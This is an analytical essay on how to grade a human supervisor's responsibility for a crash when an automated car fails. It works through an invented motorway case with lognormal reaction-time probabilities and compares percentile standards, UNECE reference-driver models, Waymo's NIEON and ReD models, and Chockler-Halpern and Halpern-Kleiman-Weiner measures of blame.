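# Graded responsibility when a human supervisor may or may not react in time

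## Reaction times, deadlines and the chance of stopping a harm

Graded responsibility is the idea that a person can be responsible for a harm to a greater or lesser degree. This idea seems natural when people supervise automated systems. A supervisor watches such a system and has the task of intervening when it fails, like the driver of a car that steers itself or an operator in the control room of a nuclear power plant. Usually the supervisor can prevent a harm only by acting before a deadline. Reaction times vary between people and from one occasion to the next, so a supervisor has some probability of meeting the deadline, usually between 0 and 1. There is dispute about how this probability affects her responsibility when she misses the deadline.

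The following case and all its numbers are invented. A car drives itself along a motorway while a woman in the driver's seat supervises. A van has stopped in her lane, and the car's sensors miss it. From the first sign that the car is not slowing down, she has 4 seconds to brake in time to avoid hitting the van. She brakes too late, and the crash injures the van's driver. In one version of the case, she had her eyes on the road the whole time, and in the other she was looking away.

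The 4 seconds are the available time, which runs from the first sign of a failure to the last moment at which intervention still prevents the harm. Her reaction time runs from the same first sign to the start of her intervention. Research on automated driving uses two similar quantities but measures them from the takeover request, the car's signal that the driver must resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between this request and the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify by a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10%. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) defines the "time budget", the counterpart of the available time, as the time to collision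 when the car issues its request.

The choice of when to start counting the supervisor's time can decide a case. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars at the limits of their steering systems issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left the lane. A driver who was watching the lane markings may have had longer to react than one who waited for the request, which is a reason to count from the first sign of the failure. But somebody must then decide what the first sign was, and moving it half a second earlier adds half a second to the supervisor's calculated time to react.

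### From reaction times to a probability

Suppose that supervisors like the woman in the car faced the same failure many thousands of times and an observer recorded every reaction time. The cumulative distribution function, F(t), is the share of those reactions that took time t or less. It starts at 0, since nobody reacts instantly, and rises towards 1 as t grows. Assuming every intervention that begins within the available time works, the supervisor prevents the harm if and only if she reacts within that time. Her probability of preventing it is then F(available time), and her probability of being too late is 1 − F(available time).

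Nuclear engineers already calculate the chance that operators will act too late. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method for estimating how often plant operators fail at a task, puts this chance at 1 − F(time available) when the time available is a fixed number. F is the cumulative distribution of the time operators need to complete the whole action and reach the plant conditions they want, which can be much longer than the time they need to begin it.

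Calculating numerical values from F requires choosing its shape. Most reaction times are close to a typical value, but some are much slower, and Liang and colleagues report that takeover times typically have this right-skewed form. The running case therefore uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the reaction time follows a bell curve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends the same distribution for the time operators require, with a spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.28 for actions inside the control room. The running case uses a wider spread of 0.5, so a reaction one standard deviation slower than the median on the logarithmic scale takes about 1.65 times as long. The median reaction time is 2.5 seconds for the attentive supervisor and 4 seconds for the one who is looking away. Measured takeover times vary considerably between studies, but the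 argument does not depend on these medians being realistic.

For a lognormal distribution with median m and spread s, the formula is

F(t) = Φ( ln(t / m) / s ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, which any spreadsheet supplies. For the attentive supervisor with 4 seconds the steps are:

- 4 / 2.5 = 1.6
- ln 1.6 = 0.470
- 0.470 / 0.5 = 0.94
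- Φ(0.94) = 0.826, or 0.83 after rounding

The same steps give the other five values.

| Available time | Attentive (median 2.5 s) | Looking away (median 4 s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 4 s | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 8 s | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Even an attentive supervisor with 4 seconds thus fails about 17 times in 100. The time available can also matter more than the supervisor's conduct. A supervisor who looks away and has 4 seconds is more likely to stop the harm (0.50) than one who watches the road and has 2 (0.33). The supervisor chooses where to look, but the time available depends mostly on the car, its speed and the traffic.

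### When acting in time is not enough

So far we have assumed that every timely intervention works, but real ones sometimes fail because the supervisor brakes when she should have steered, or brakes too gently. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake after the takeover request but could do nothing further to prevent a collision. Louw et al. (2017) found that a long takeover time did not predict whether drivers crashed, whereas starting the avoiding manoeuvre late, relative to the closing gap, did. The start of braking or swerving that could avert the crash is therefore a better marker for the end of the reaction time than a hand on the wheel.

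The corrected prevention probability is F(available time) × w, where w is the chance that an intervention works, given that it came in time. With w = 0.9, the attentive supervisor's 0.83 falls to 0.74. This agrees with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formula, in which operators succeed only if they have enough time and make no disabling error in that time. A single w is still a simplification, since a driver who begins to brake with 3 seconds left has more room to correct a mistake than one who begins with a tenth of a second left. In the running case, w is 1.

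It also treats the available time as exactly 4 seconds, though nobody knows a deadline that precisely. The Commission's staff warn that a fixed deadline understates the chance of failure. In their example, operators need a median of 20 minutes and have 30. The chance of lateness is about 1 in 8,000 if the 30 minutes is fixed, but about 1 in 340 if it varies with a 95th percentile of 35 minutes. The effect is large because lateness was already very rare, so nearly all of it came from the extremes. In the running case the effect is modest. If the 4 seconds were the median of a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.2, the attentive supervisor's probability would drop from 0.83 to 0.81.

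### What a single number hides

Asking only whether the typical supervisor would have reacted in time ignores the distribution of reaction times, and engineers have often done something similar. Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues (2024) report in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that analysts of nuclear plants typically use a single value for the time a crew requires, such as the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile, which can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and conditions. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) similarly thought that research on cars had given up inclusive design for means and medians. Stanton advised designing for the full range of response times in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

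Treating the ability to prevent a harm as all-or-nothing distorts judgments of responsibility. Suppose the attentive supervisor counts as "able" to prevent the crash whenever the available time exceeds her median reaction time of 2.5 seconds. Increasing the available time from 2.4 to 2.6 seconds changes her from unable to able, though her probability of preventing the crash rises only from 0.47 to 0.53. Her classification is still the same at 8 seconds, when that probability has reached 0.99.

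Using the mean instead of the median can also change whether a supervisor counts as able to react in time, even though she is no different. Slow reactions in the long tail pull the mean above the median, to about 4.5 seconds for the supervisor who is looking away. If she has a window of 4.2 seconds, she counts as able to react in time by the median but not by the mean.

None of this proves that a threshold is a mistake. A rule that people are to follow needs a line somewhere, and any line produces a jump. But supervisors do not suddenly gain the power to prevent the crash at that line, so it has to be defended as a decision about what to demand of them.

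### Cause, blame and liability

"Responsible" has several meanings, and the chance of stopping a harm bears on each of them differently. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, mention legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Role responsibility, which consists of the duties that come with a position, is the easiest of the four to assign. The woman in the car has it simply because supervising is her job there.

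Causal responsibility is how much an agent's conduct contributed to an outcome, whether or not the agent was at fault. At least two things contributed to the crash with the van, since it would not have happened if the sensors had registered the van or if the supervisor had braked sooner. Blameworthiness is how much blame an agent deserves, given what the agent could do and know. The attentive supervisor has an obvious defence, which is that she was doing what a supervisor should do and happened to react slowly. How good the defence is depends on what "could" means. Beckers and colleagues count having the opportunity in time as part of a driver's ability, alongside competence and skill, but if people like her take the opportunity 83 times in 100, it is unclear whether she had it.

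Legal liability concerns whom the law punishes or makes pay, and it can fall on somebody who deserves no blame. Beckers and colleagues note that manufacturers of partially automated cars assign liability to drivers through terms of use that require them to be ready to take over at any time. Blame can also exceed causal contribution. A supervisor who was looking away when she had only 2 seconds to react did something wrong, but an attentive supervisor would probably have crashed too.

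### Before and after the event

Before the failure, the attentive supervisor with 4 seconds has a prevention probability of 0.83. After the crash, we know that her reaction took longer than 4 seconds, so the probability that she was in time is zero. The two figures are consistent because they are based on different information. Similarly, Liang and colleagues explain that researchers analysing a past takeover subtract the observed takeover time from the time budget to find how much time was left. But a designer has to estimate the takeover time in advance and add a margin for error.

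Whether to judge supervisors by what they could know and choose beforehand or by what then happened depends on the kind of responsibility. Imagine two attentive supervisors in identical cars, one of whom brakes after 3.5 seconds and the other after 4.5. They are alike in what they could know and choose beforehand. Only the second brakes too late, so only she is among the causes of an injury, and only in her case is there anyone to compensate. Someone who also thinks she is more blameworthy must base that judgment on a second of delay that she did not choose.

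A crash is evidence that the supervisor was inattentive, but weaker evidence than one might think. Suppose the supervisor always has 4 seconds to react, and is attentive in half of all failures and looking away in the other half. Out of 200 failures, the 100 with an attentive supervisor lead to about 17 crashes and the other 100 lead to 50. A crash therefore raises the probability of inattention from 50% to about 75%. A judge who took a late reaction as proof of inattention would be wrong in about a quarter of crashes.

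### Three ways to reach a verdict

A fixed standard is one way to turn these probabilities into a verdict. It sets in advance how quickly a supervisor must react, based either on the time that a stated share of some reference group meets (a percentile standard) or on a reference driver, a model of a competent driver that investigators use to decide whether a crash was preventable. A rival approach judges the supervisor's conduct. It subtracts her actual chance of preventing the harm from the chance she would have had under the best conduct open to her, and holds her responsible for the difference, the lost chance of prevention. Others would divide responsibility between the supervisor and the automated system, so that her share depends partly on how much the system left for her to do and how much time it gave her.

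These views lead to different judgments of an attentive supervisor who brakes half a second too late. She is at fault under a fixed standard if it is strict enough. If responsibility depends on the chance of prevention she threw away, she bears none, because she was doing the best she could. If responsibility is divided, she may still bear some of it for the crash, with the rest going to the car that failed to detect the van.

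## Judging supervisors by a fixed standard

An employer or judge investigating a crash rarely knows how likely this particular supervisor was to react in time. F(t) describes thousands of reactions to the same failure, but the investigator usually has only one, which came too late. This is the best reason for a fixed standard. A group's reaction times are much easier to measure, and once somebody has chosen the required time, the investigator needs to know only how long the supervisor took, not whether she is always slow or was slow that afternoon.

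A fixed standard also treats like cases alike. Two supervisors who took 4.5 seconds to react in the same circumstances get the same verdict, even if one of them can afford an expert to testify that she is normally fast. Because the standard is public, supervisors, manufacturers and insurers can plan for it before anything goes wrong.

Advance notice is less useful here than for most rules, though. A driver can obey a speed limit by looking at the speedometer and easing off the pedal, but she cannot decide to react within 4.2 seconds. She can decide to watch the road, keep her foot near the brake and not supervise a car when she is tired, but even then she may react too slowly. The 4.2-second standard is more useful to manufacturers, who decide how early the car warns the supervisor.

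### Responsibility by role

Under the strictest standard, the supervisor is responsible for any harm she was supposed to prevent, whatever her chance of preventing it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), comes close to this. It contains rules for approving cars with driver control assistance systems, which steer and control the speed while a driver supervises. According to its introduction, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor both the surroundings and the system. The driver remains responsible even when the system starts a manoeuvre itself.

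In the running case, this rule makes the woman in the car responsible whether she had 2, 4 or 8 seconds and whether or not she was watching. Her probability of preventing the crash ranges from 0.08 to 0.99 across these versions, but her responsibility stays the same. The rule is easy to apply and ensures that someone always had the job of preventing the crash.

The regulation is weak support for blaming a driver who reacts slowly. UNECE states that it does not intend to set requirements for drivers, and the responsibility it describes is a role responsibility for controlling the vehicle. It does not follow that a driver who did her job but reacted slowly deserves blame or ought to pay.

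UNECE also considers the supervisor's chances of avoiding harm. It defines "controllability" as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided when a hazardous condition occurs. Manufacturers must keep the system's actions controllable, including those that result from failures, and must take the driver's potential reaction time into account. The provision specifies neither a reaction time in seconds nor the share of drivers who must be able to cope. The manufacturer thus has a duty to give the driver a chance to react, but the driver's responsibility does not depend on whether the manufacturer fulfilled that duty, and a supervisor who had 2 seconds to react could fairly object to this.

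She could also complain that UNECE expected her attention to lapse. In its introduction, UNECE warns that the better the system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. The car must therefore monitor the driver's hands or eyes, warn her if she seems disengaged and stop if she does not respond. UNECE concedes that this monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose eyes are on the road while her mind is elsewhere. Assigning responsibility by role means investigators don't have to find out whether a driver was paying attention, but it also treats attentive and inattentive drivers the same.

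### Percentile standards

A percentile standard takes human variation into account. If the reference group is attentive supervisors in the running case, the q-th percentile of their reaction times is

t(q) = m × exp(s × z),

where m is the median, s is the spread and z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share q below it. For the 85th percentile z is 1.04, which gives 2.5 × exp(0.52) = 4.2 seconds. The 50th percentile is 2.5 seconds and the 90th is 4.7.

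Two easily confused rules can use these numbers. Under a window test, the available time is fair only if at least q per cent of attentive supervisors would react within it, and if it is unfair, no supervisor is at fault for being too late. Under a personal test, a supervisor is at fault only if she was slower than the q-th percentile.

Under the window test, 4 seconds is fair at the 50th percentile and unfair at the 85th, because 83% of attentive supervisors react within that time. A higher percentile protects supervisors in this test, though it may sound more demanding. At the 85th percentile, no supervisor is at fault for the crash, whether she was attentive, looking away, or asleep, because the result doesn't depend on what she did with the time she had. At the 50th percentile, everyone who brakes too late is at fault, including the 17% of attentive supervisors who do.

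Defenders of the reaction-time standard can reply that sleeping at the wheel breaks a separate duty to watch the road, which applies however much time there was to react. That is true, and sensible rules would include both the duty and the standard. But then the standard no longer settles the case, because someone still has to decide how much responsibility the driver bears for sleeping through a failure she would probably have stopped if awake.

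The personal test avoids excusing everyone at once, but a share 1 − q of attentive supervisors fail it by construction. At the 85th percentile, 15 in every 100 are too slow even though they are doing exactly what they should. Training does not reduce this share if the authorities recalculate the percentile afterwards, since 15 in every 100 newly trained supervisors will be slower than the new figure.

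Many supervisors who fall short will never be accused, because they still stop the car in time. The table shows how many would crash and be at fault by the personal test, out of 100 failures with an attentive supervisor and 100 with one who is looking away. Each supervisor has 4 seconds to stop the car.

| Percentile | Required reaction time | Attentive supervisors at fault | Supervisors looking away at fault |
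| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50th | 2.5 s | 17 | 50 |
| 85th | 4.2 s | 15 | 46 |
| 90th | 4.7 s | 10 | 37 |

Raising the cutoff from the 50th to the 90th percentile clears 7 attentive supervisors, but also 13 who were looking away. The share of attentive people among those at fault falls only from a quarter to about a fifth. The test separates the two groups poorly because their reaction times overlap so much. It is also sensitive to the choice of percentile, since a supervisor who brakes after 4.5 seconds is at fault at the 85th percentile but not at the 90th.

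The personal test also goes wrong when time is very short. Suppose the supervisor takes 4.5 seconds to react but has only 2. She is at fault under the 85th-percentile standard of 4.2 seconds, although someone who met that standard would have crashed too. An obvious fix is to add the condition that a reaction at the required speed would have prevented the crash.

With this condition, however, the personal test turns into the window test:

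- If a reaction of 4.2 seconds would have prevented the crash, the available time was at least 4.2 seconds. Anyone who crashed took longer than the available time, and therefore longer than 4.2 seconds. All of them are at fault.
- If a reaction of 4.2 seconds would have been too late, the condition fails for everyone, and none of them is at fault.

Under a fixed standard, the verdict depends only on the time available, not on the supervisor's own reaction time. This holds for any required reaction time, whatever its source, as long as every timely intervention works. Excusing an attentive supervisor and blaming a sleeping one for the same crash therefore requires a rule about their conduct.

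Changing the percentile also doesn't eliminate the errors. The 50th has some appeal because the question is then whether a typical attentive supervisor would more likely than not have reacted in time, which resembles a legal test for causation. A higher percentile protects a larger share of attentive supervisors from blame, but it also increases the number of failures for which no supervisor is at fault. To ensure that no more than 1 in 100 attentive supervisors is at fault, the window test would have to use the 99th percentile, which is 8 seconds in the running case. A supervisor with less than 8 seconds to react could then sleep without being at fault for the crash.

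### The reference drivers in Regulation 157

Investigators can simulate a reference driver in the same situation instead of choosing a percentile. The best-known rules of this kind are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive the car on motorway-like roads and hand control back when necessary. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). The European Union covers the approval of automated driving systems by listing the regulation among its compulsory UN regulations.

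An approved system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In Annex 3, UNECE counts a collision as preventable if a simulation of "a competent and careful human driver" would have avoided it. The annex covers three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. It includes two driver models as guidance.

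When another car cuts in, the first model driver responds in fixed steps:

1. The other car's centre moves more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car begins to slow down.
4. The driver brakes, reaching 0.774 g (about three quarters of the acceleration of gravity) after 0.6 seconds, provided that the cars would otherwise collide in less than 2 seconds.

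Braking therefore starts at least 1.15 seconds after the other car crosses the threshold. The two delays are fixed, so the model has no distribution of reaction times. It gives a yes or no answer for any given situation. It is therefore a window test that uses the model's reaction time instead of the percentile.

If investigators applied UNECE's 1.15-second reaction time to the running case, they would judge the crash preventable whether the supervisor had 8, 4 or 2 seconds. With 2 seconds, two thirds of attentive supervisors would crash, and all of those who crashed would fall short of the standard. Only about 6 in 100 attentive supervisors in the running case react within 1.15 seconds. The case is invented, so this does not prove that UNECE's figure is too short. But there is reason to expect supervisors to be slower than the model, because a driver who sees a hazard can brake at once,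 whereas a supervisor first has to realise that the car is not going to brake.

The second model came from an objection about how drivers brake. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), researchers at the European Commission pointed out that the regulation's earlier models either do nothing or brake fully. Real drivers often slow down gently before an emergency develops. The researchers found that this anticipation greatly reduces the number of situations that count as unpreventable, and they proposed a "fuzzy safety model" that imitates it. "Fuzzy" means that the model rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1, while the earlier ones classed a situation as either dangerous or not.

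UNECE included this as the second model in Annex 3. Take a car travelling at a steady 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary obstacle. The calculation starts from two stopping distances:

- During the model's reaction time of 0.75 seconds the car travels 22.5 metres.
- Comfortable braking at 4 m/s² takes another 30² / (2 × 4) = 112.5 metres, or 135 metres in total.
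- The hardest braking in the model, 6 m/s², takes 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres, or 97.5 metres in total.

The danger score rises from 0 when the obstacle is 135 metres away to 1 when it is 97.5 metres away, and the planned deceleration rises with it from 4 to 6 m/s². Halfway between these distances, the score is 0.5 and the driver plans to brake at 5 m/s². A second score covers the possibility that a moving vehicle ahead will suddenly brake hard. If only that score is above zero, the driver slows more gently, at up to 4 m/s².

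Such anticipation is harder to demand of a supervisor. An automated car is meant to handle ordinary traffic, and it will usually slow down for the obstacle without help. A supervisor who braked at every early sign of danger would spend much of the journey overriding a system that was working. If she waits to see whether the car reacts, she loses some of the time that the fuzzy model's driver uses. Whether she waited too long depends on how often the car handles such obstacles by itself, which is not among the model's inputs.

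### How the models compare with real drivers

A reference driver is a good standard only if competent people can do what it does. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both UNECE models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars, removed the driver's braking so that the car kept its speed, and simulated each model's response instead. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

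| | First model (fixed delays) | Second model (fuzzy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Later than the human driver | 27 | 10 |
| Earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Median difference from the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The model does not use that speed to detect a cut-in, and its delays are the same however urgent the situation is, whereas real drivers' reaction times depend on how a situation develops. The fuzzy model, by contrast, braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver did in five events, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model seems neither competent nor careful and that the second may be overly careful.

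The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first model, since the researchers selected near-crashes, in which the human driver had by definition avoided a crash. This selection probably explains only a small part of the difference, because only 3 of the 685 events in their initial search were crashes, while the model crashed in 3 of 38. They also left out distracted drivers, which makes sense for a standard of competence, and drivers who steered away, because the models can only brake. The sample is small and young, with 66% of the drivers under 35, and covers only one of the three situations in Annex 3.

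The European Commission researchers had compared four models using real traffic data and found the fuzzy model the most suitable. Olleja and colleagues note that those data came from everyday motorway driving. Good performance there is weak evidence of how the model performs in emergencies, which is where people would use it to judge a supervisor.

Both errors would matter if investigators applied the models to people. The first model would class the three crashes as unpreventable, so a supervisor who slept through one of them would escape blame even though the original driver had avoided it. The second, fuzzy model could lead to unfair blame. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly within its lane and a second or two later swerves across. The fuzzy model may already have slowed down for the drift, which even a careful person could reasonably ignore. The crash would then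 count as preventable, although such a person might not have been able to prevent it.

### Waymo's models and the driver who does not exist

The robotaxi company Waymo uses its own reference drivers. Its NIEON model (Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict) estimates when a sober driver who is looking at the danger would respond. It assumes that drivers predict what others will do and respond when events surprise them. This addresses the main complaint about fixed delays, because a sudden swerve is more surprising than a slow drift.

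In 2026 Waymo introduced a successor called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with the Dutch university TU Delft. NIEON mainly models when a driver reacts. ReD also simulates how she deals with uncertainty about other people's intentions and whether she brakes, swerves or does both. Like the fuzzy model, it can slow down before a conflict develops. Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for what one can reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver, and uses it to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes. Olleja and colleagues' results are a reason to test ReD independently in emergencies before anyone relies on it.

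Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, used NIEON in this way. They took fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if Waymo's system had been driving the vehicle that had to respond to someone else's dangerous behaviour. The system entered a conflict in 16 simulations and prevented a collision in 12 of them. NIEON prevented 10 collisions, made another 5 less severe, and did not reduce the severity of the remaining one. The system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

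A difference of 2 collisions in 16 is small, and Waymo developed both the system and the benchmark. For judging supervisors, the 6 collisions that NIEON failed to prevent are more interesting. NIEON took over each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's system had set, much as a supervisor has to deal with whatever situation the car has created. The car can therefore put even a driver who never looks away in a situation where it is too late to avoid a crash.

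Scanlon and colleagues write that NIEON's consistent, always-attentive driver "does not exist in the human population". That is acceptable for testing automated cars, because if the standard is too strict, the manufacturer has to improve the car, and the public may be safer. UNECE likewise expects automated systems to avoid some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards. Using these models to judge people needs a separate justification, because a supervisor cannot redesign herself to meet a standard that no human consistently meets.

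Such a model is therefore more useful for clearing supervisors than for blaming them. If the model's always-attentive driver would have crashed too, a supervisor's slow reaction is a poor reason to blame her, although investigators may still ask whether she was asleep. If the model driver would have avoided the crash, the result doesn't show how many attentive people would have done the same. In the running case, that could be 99 in 100 if she had 8 seconds, or 33 in 100 if she had 2.

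## Measuring responsibility by the lost chance of prevention

Unlike a fixed standard, the lost chance of prevention takes account of what the supervisor did with her time as well as how much of it she had. If the best she could have done was to watch the road, an attentive supervisor loses nothing, while looking away loses a chance of 0.24 with 2 seconds, 0.33 with 4 and 0.07 with 8. (These figures come from unrounded probabilities.)

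Looking away matters most when the available time is neither very short nor very long. With 2 seconds, the supervisor will usually be too late even if she is watching, and with 8 she will usually be in time even if she looks away. The lost chance of prevention peaks at 0.36, when she has about 3.2 seconds. Two supervisors who behave identically can therefore bear quite different responsibility because they had different amounts of time to react, which neither of them chose. That is not absurd in itself, since closing one's eyes for a second is worse on a motorway than in an empty car park. But a driver knows whether she is in a car park, whereas a supervisor often doesn't know how many seconds she will have.

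### Expected responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern define such a number in two steps. The first is a "degree of responsibility" for cases in which all the facts are known. The degree is 0 if an act did not cause the outcome. Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on this act alone. When a candidate wins 6 votes to 5, each of his six voters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. When he wins 11 to 0, five others would have to switch first, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

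An agent's "degree of blame" is her expected degree of responsibility across the situations she considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

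A supervisor who looks away is in a similar position, because she does not know how quickly she will react this time. Suppose she has 4 seconds, and that whenever she would be in time while looking away, she would also be in time while watching. Out of 100 failures:

- In 50, she brakes in time even though she is looking away.
- In 33, she would be in time only if she were watching.
- In 17, she is too late either way.

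Looking away causes a crash only in the 33 cases. In those cases, its degree of responsibility is 1 if we treat her speed on the day as a fixed background condition. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.33, the same as the lost chance of prevention.

In crashes where the supervisor has a degree of 1, the sensors' failure to detect the van also has a degree of 1, because the crash depended on it too. The degrees are not shares of a whole, so dividing responsibility between supervisor and car requires a different method, such as Shapley division.

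Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, though they accept that moral judgments seem to need both. A supervisor's alternatives are hard to ignore, because whether she should have been watching depends partly on how much of a burden watching would have been.

### The effort of watching

Max Kleiman-Weiner and Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include this cost. Their measure begins with a difference in probability:

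δ = max(0, P(crash if she looks away) − P(crash if she watches)).

With 4 seconds this is 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33. If watching would have made the crash more likely, δ would be 0.

They then consider Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Here δ is 1, its highest possible value, but people do not normally blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore multiply δ by a mitigation factor:

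(N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

The extra cost is the cost of the alternative minus the cost of what the agent did, or zero if the difference is negative. N is larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. If the extra effort of watching is a quarter of N, the factor is 3/4 and the supervisor's blameworthiness falls from 0.33 to 0.24. It would be 0.18 with 2 seconds and 0.05 with 8 seconds.

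When an agent has several alternatives, her blameworthiness is the highest figure that any of them yields. Suppose the supervisor could also have watched the road with her foot hovering over the brake, which would have lowered her median reaction time to 2 seconds. Her chance of stopping in 4 seconds would have been 0.92, and δ would be 0.42. But if the effort this takes is half of N, the result is only 0.21. Simply watching gives 0.24, so the more demanding alternative does not increase her blameworthiness. If effort did not count, even a supervisor who watched the road normally would have a δ of 0.09, because hovering her foot over the brake would have raised her chance of stopping by that much.

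Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation, so the quarter used here was invented for the example. One can also object that effort should not count at all, because watching was the supervisor's job. A night guard who falls asleep cannot excuse himself by saying that staying awake is tiring. But few people can stare for hours at a road that the car is handling perfectly well, and regulators expect drivers' attention to lapse. A reasonable compromise is to count only the effort beyond what she could have foreseen when she took on the task.

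The cost term is easier to defend when it reflects why the supervisor looked away. Suppose two supervisors lose the same chance of preventing a crash, one because she was watching a film and the other because she was helping a choking passenger. The first would have given up very little by watching the road, but the second would have given up a great deal, perhaps nearly N, so her blameworthiness is close to zero.

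The choice of alternatives also needs defending. The woman in the car could have switched the system off and driven herself, in which case she would probably have noticed the van and slowed down as a matter of routine. If that option is on the list, even the attentive supervisor gave up some chance of avoiding the crash. The other crashes the system prevents wouldn't reduce her blame, since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assess blameworthiness for one outcome at a time. To judge how well somebody supervised, the list must include only the options she had after she started supervising. Whether she should have used the system at all is a separate question, and often someone else made that decision.

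### What she believed and what she should have believed

A supervisor who thinks that her car never misses an obstacle will also think that she loses no chance of preventing a collision by looking away. If her blameworthiness depended only on her own probability estimates, it would be zero, and knowing less about the system would help protect a supervisor from blame.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject this with two examples. A driver who has drunk several beers may honestly believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor may honestly believe that a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In the doctor's case, they would use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the relevant literature. Their formula works with any probabilities, so choosing which ones to use is a separate moral or legal decision.

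For the supervisor, the choice between her own estimate and the correct one can matter more than the burden of watching. Suppose the car gives her 4 seconds to react but she believed it would give her 8. Looking away lowers her chance of prevention by 0.07 on her own estimate and by 0.33 on the correct one. If she ignored a clear warning in the manual, 0.33 is the fairer figure. If the manufacturer promised 8 seconds and she had no reason to doubt it, 0.07 is fairer, and the difference is a reason to examine that promise.

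The probabilities she should have had are therefore the ones a reasonable effort to find out would have given her, which may not be the true ones. Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories have used the agent's actual beliefs before acting, the beliefs she ought to have had, and the beliefs she had after the event.

### Whether looking away made the difference

Of the 50 crashes in 100 failures when the supervisor looks away with 4 seconds available, watching would have prevented 33, or 65%. This is the attributable fraction, the share of harms under the actual conduct that the better conduct would have prevented:

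attributable fraction = (p attentive − p looking away) / (1 − p looking away),

where p is the prevention probability. The numerator is the lost chance. Dividing by the probability of a crash while looking away restricts the calculation to cases in which there was a crash.

| Available time | Crashes per 100 failures while looking away | Of these, preventable by watching | Lost chance | Attributable fraction |
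| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 92 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 4 s | 50 | 33 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 8 s | 8 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The case with 8 seconds has the smallest lost chance and the largest attributable fraction. Looking away rarely leads to a crash, but nearly everyone who is watching stops within 8 seconds, so when a crash does happen, inattention is almost certainly the reason. With 2 seconds, looking away loses a considerable chance of preventing a crash, but the attributable fraction is smaller because most of the crashes would have happened anyway.

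The lost chance measures how much the supervisor risked by looking away, while the attributable fraction is the probability that this crash happened because she looked away. Blameworthiness depends on what she could know and choose, which favours the lost chance. Judging whether her inattention contributed to this particular van driver's injury requires the attributable fraction.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, makes a similar distinction. An agent deciding whether to act should calculate her degree of blame from the probabilities she has beforehand. If she wants to know how much she is to blame for what has happened, it makes more sense to use the probabilities she has afterwards. Applying the same formula to each set of probabilities gives both figures for the supervisor. Before the outcome is known, her expected degree of responsibility is 33 in 100. The crash rules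 out the 50 cases in which she would have braked in time, which leaves 33 in 50.

The attributable fraction relies on the assumption that anyone who would be in time while looking away would also be in time while watching. This is plausible but not certain. For example, watching an uneventful road might make a supervisor drowsy, and she might have been more alert after glancing at her phone. If a few people would be in time only while looking away, more of the 83 in 100 who stop the car when watching must come from the group that crashes when looking away. The formula therefore gives a minimum. Without the assumption, the true fraction lies between 0.27 and 0.36 for 2 seconds, between 0.65 and 1 for 4 seconds, and between 0.88 and 1 for 8 seconds.

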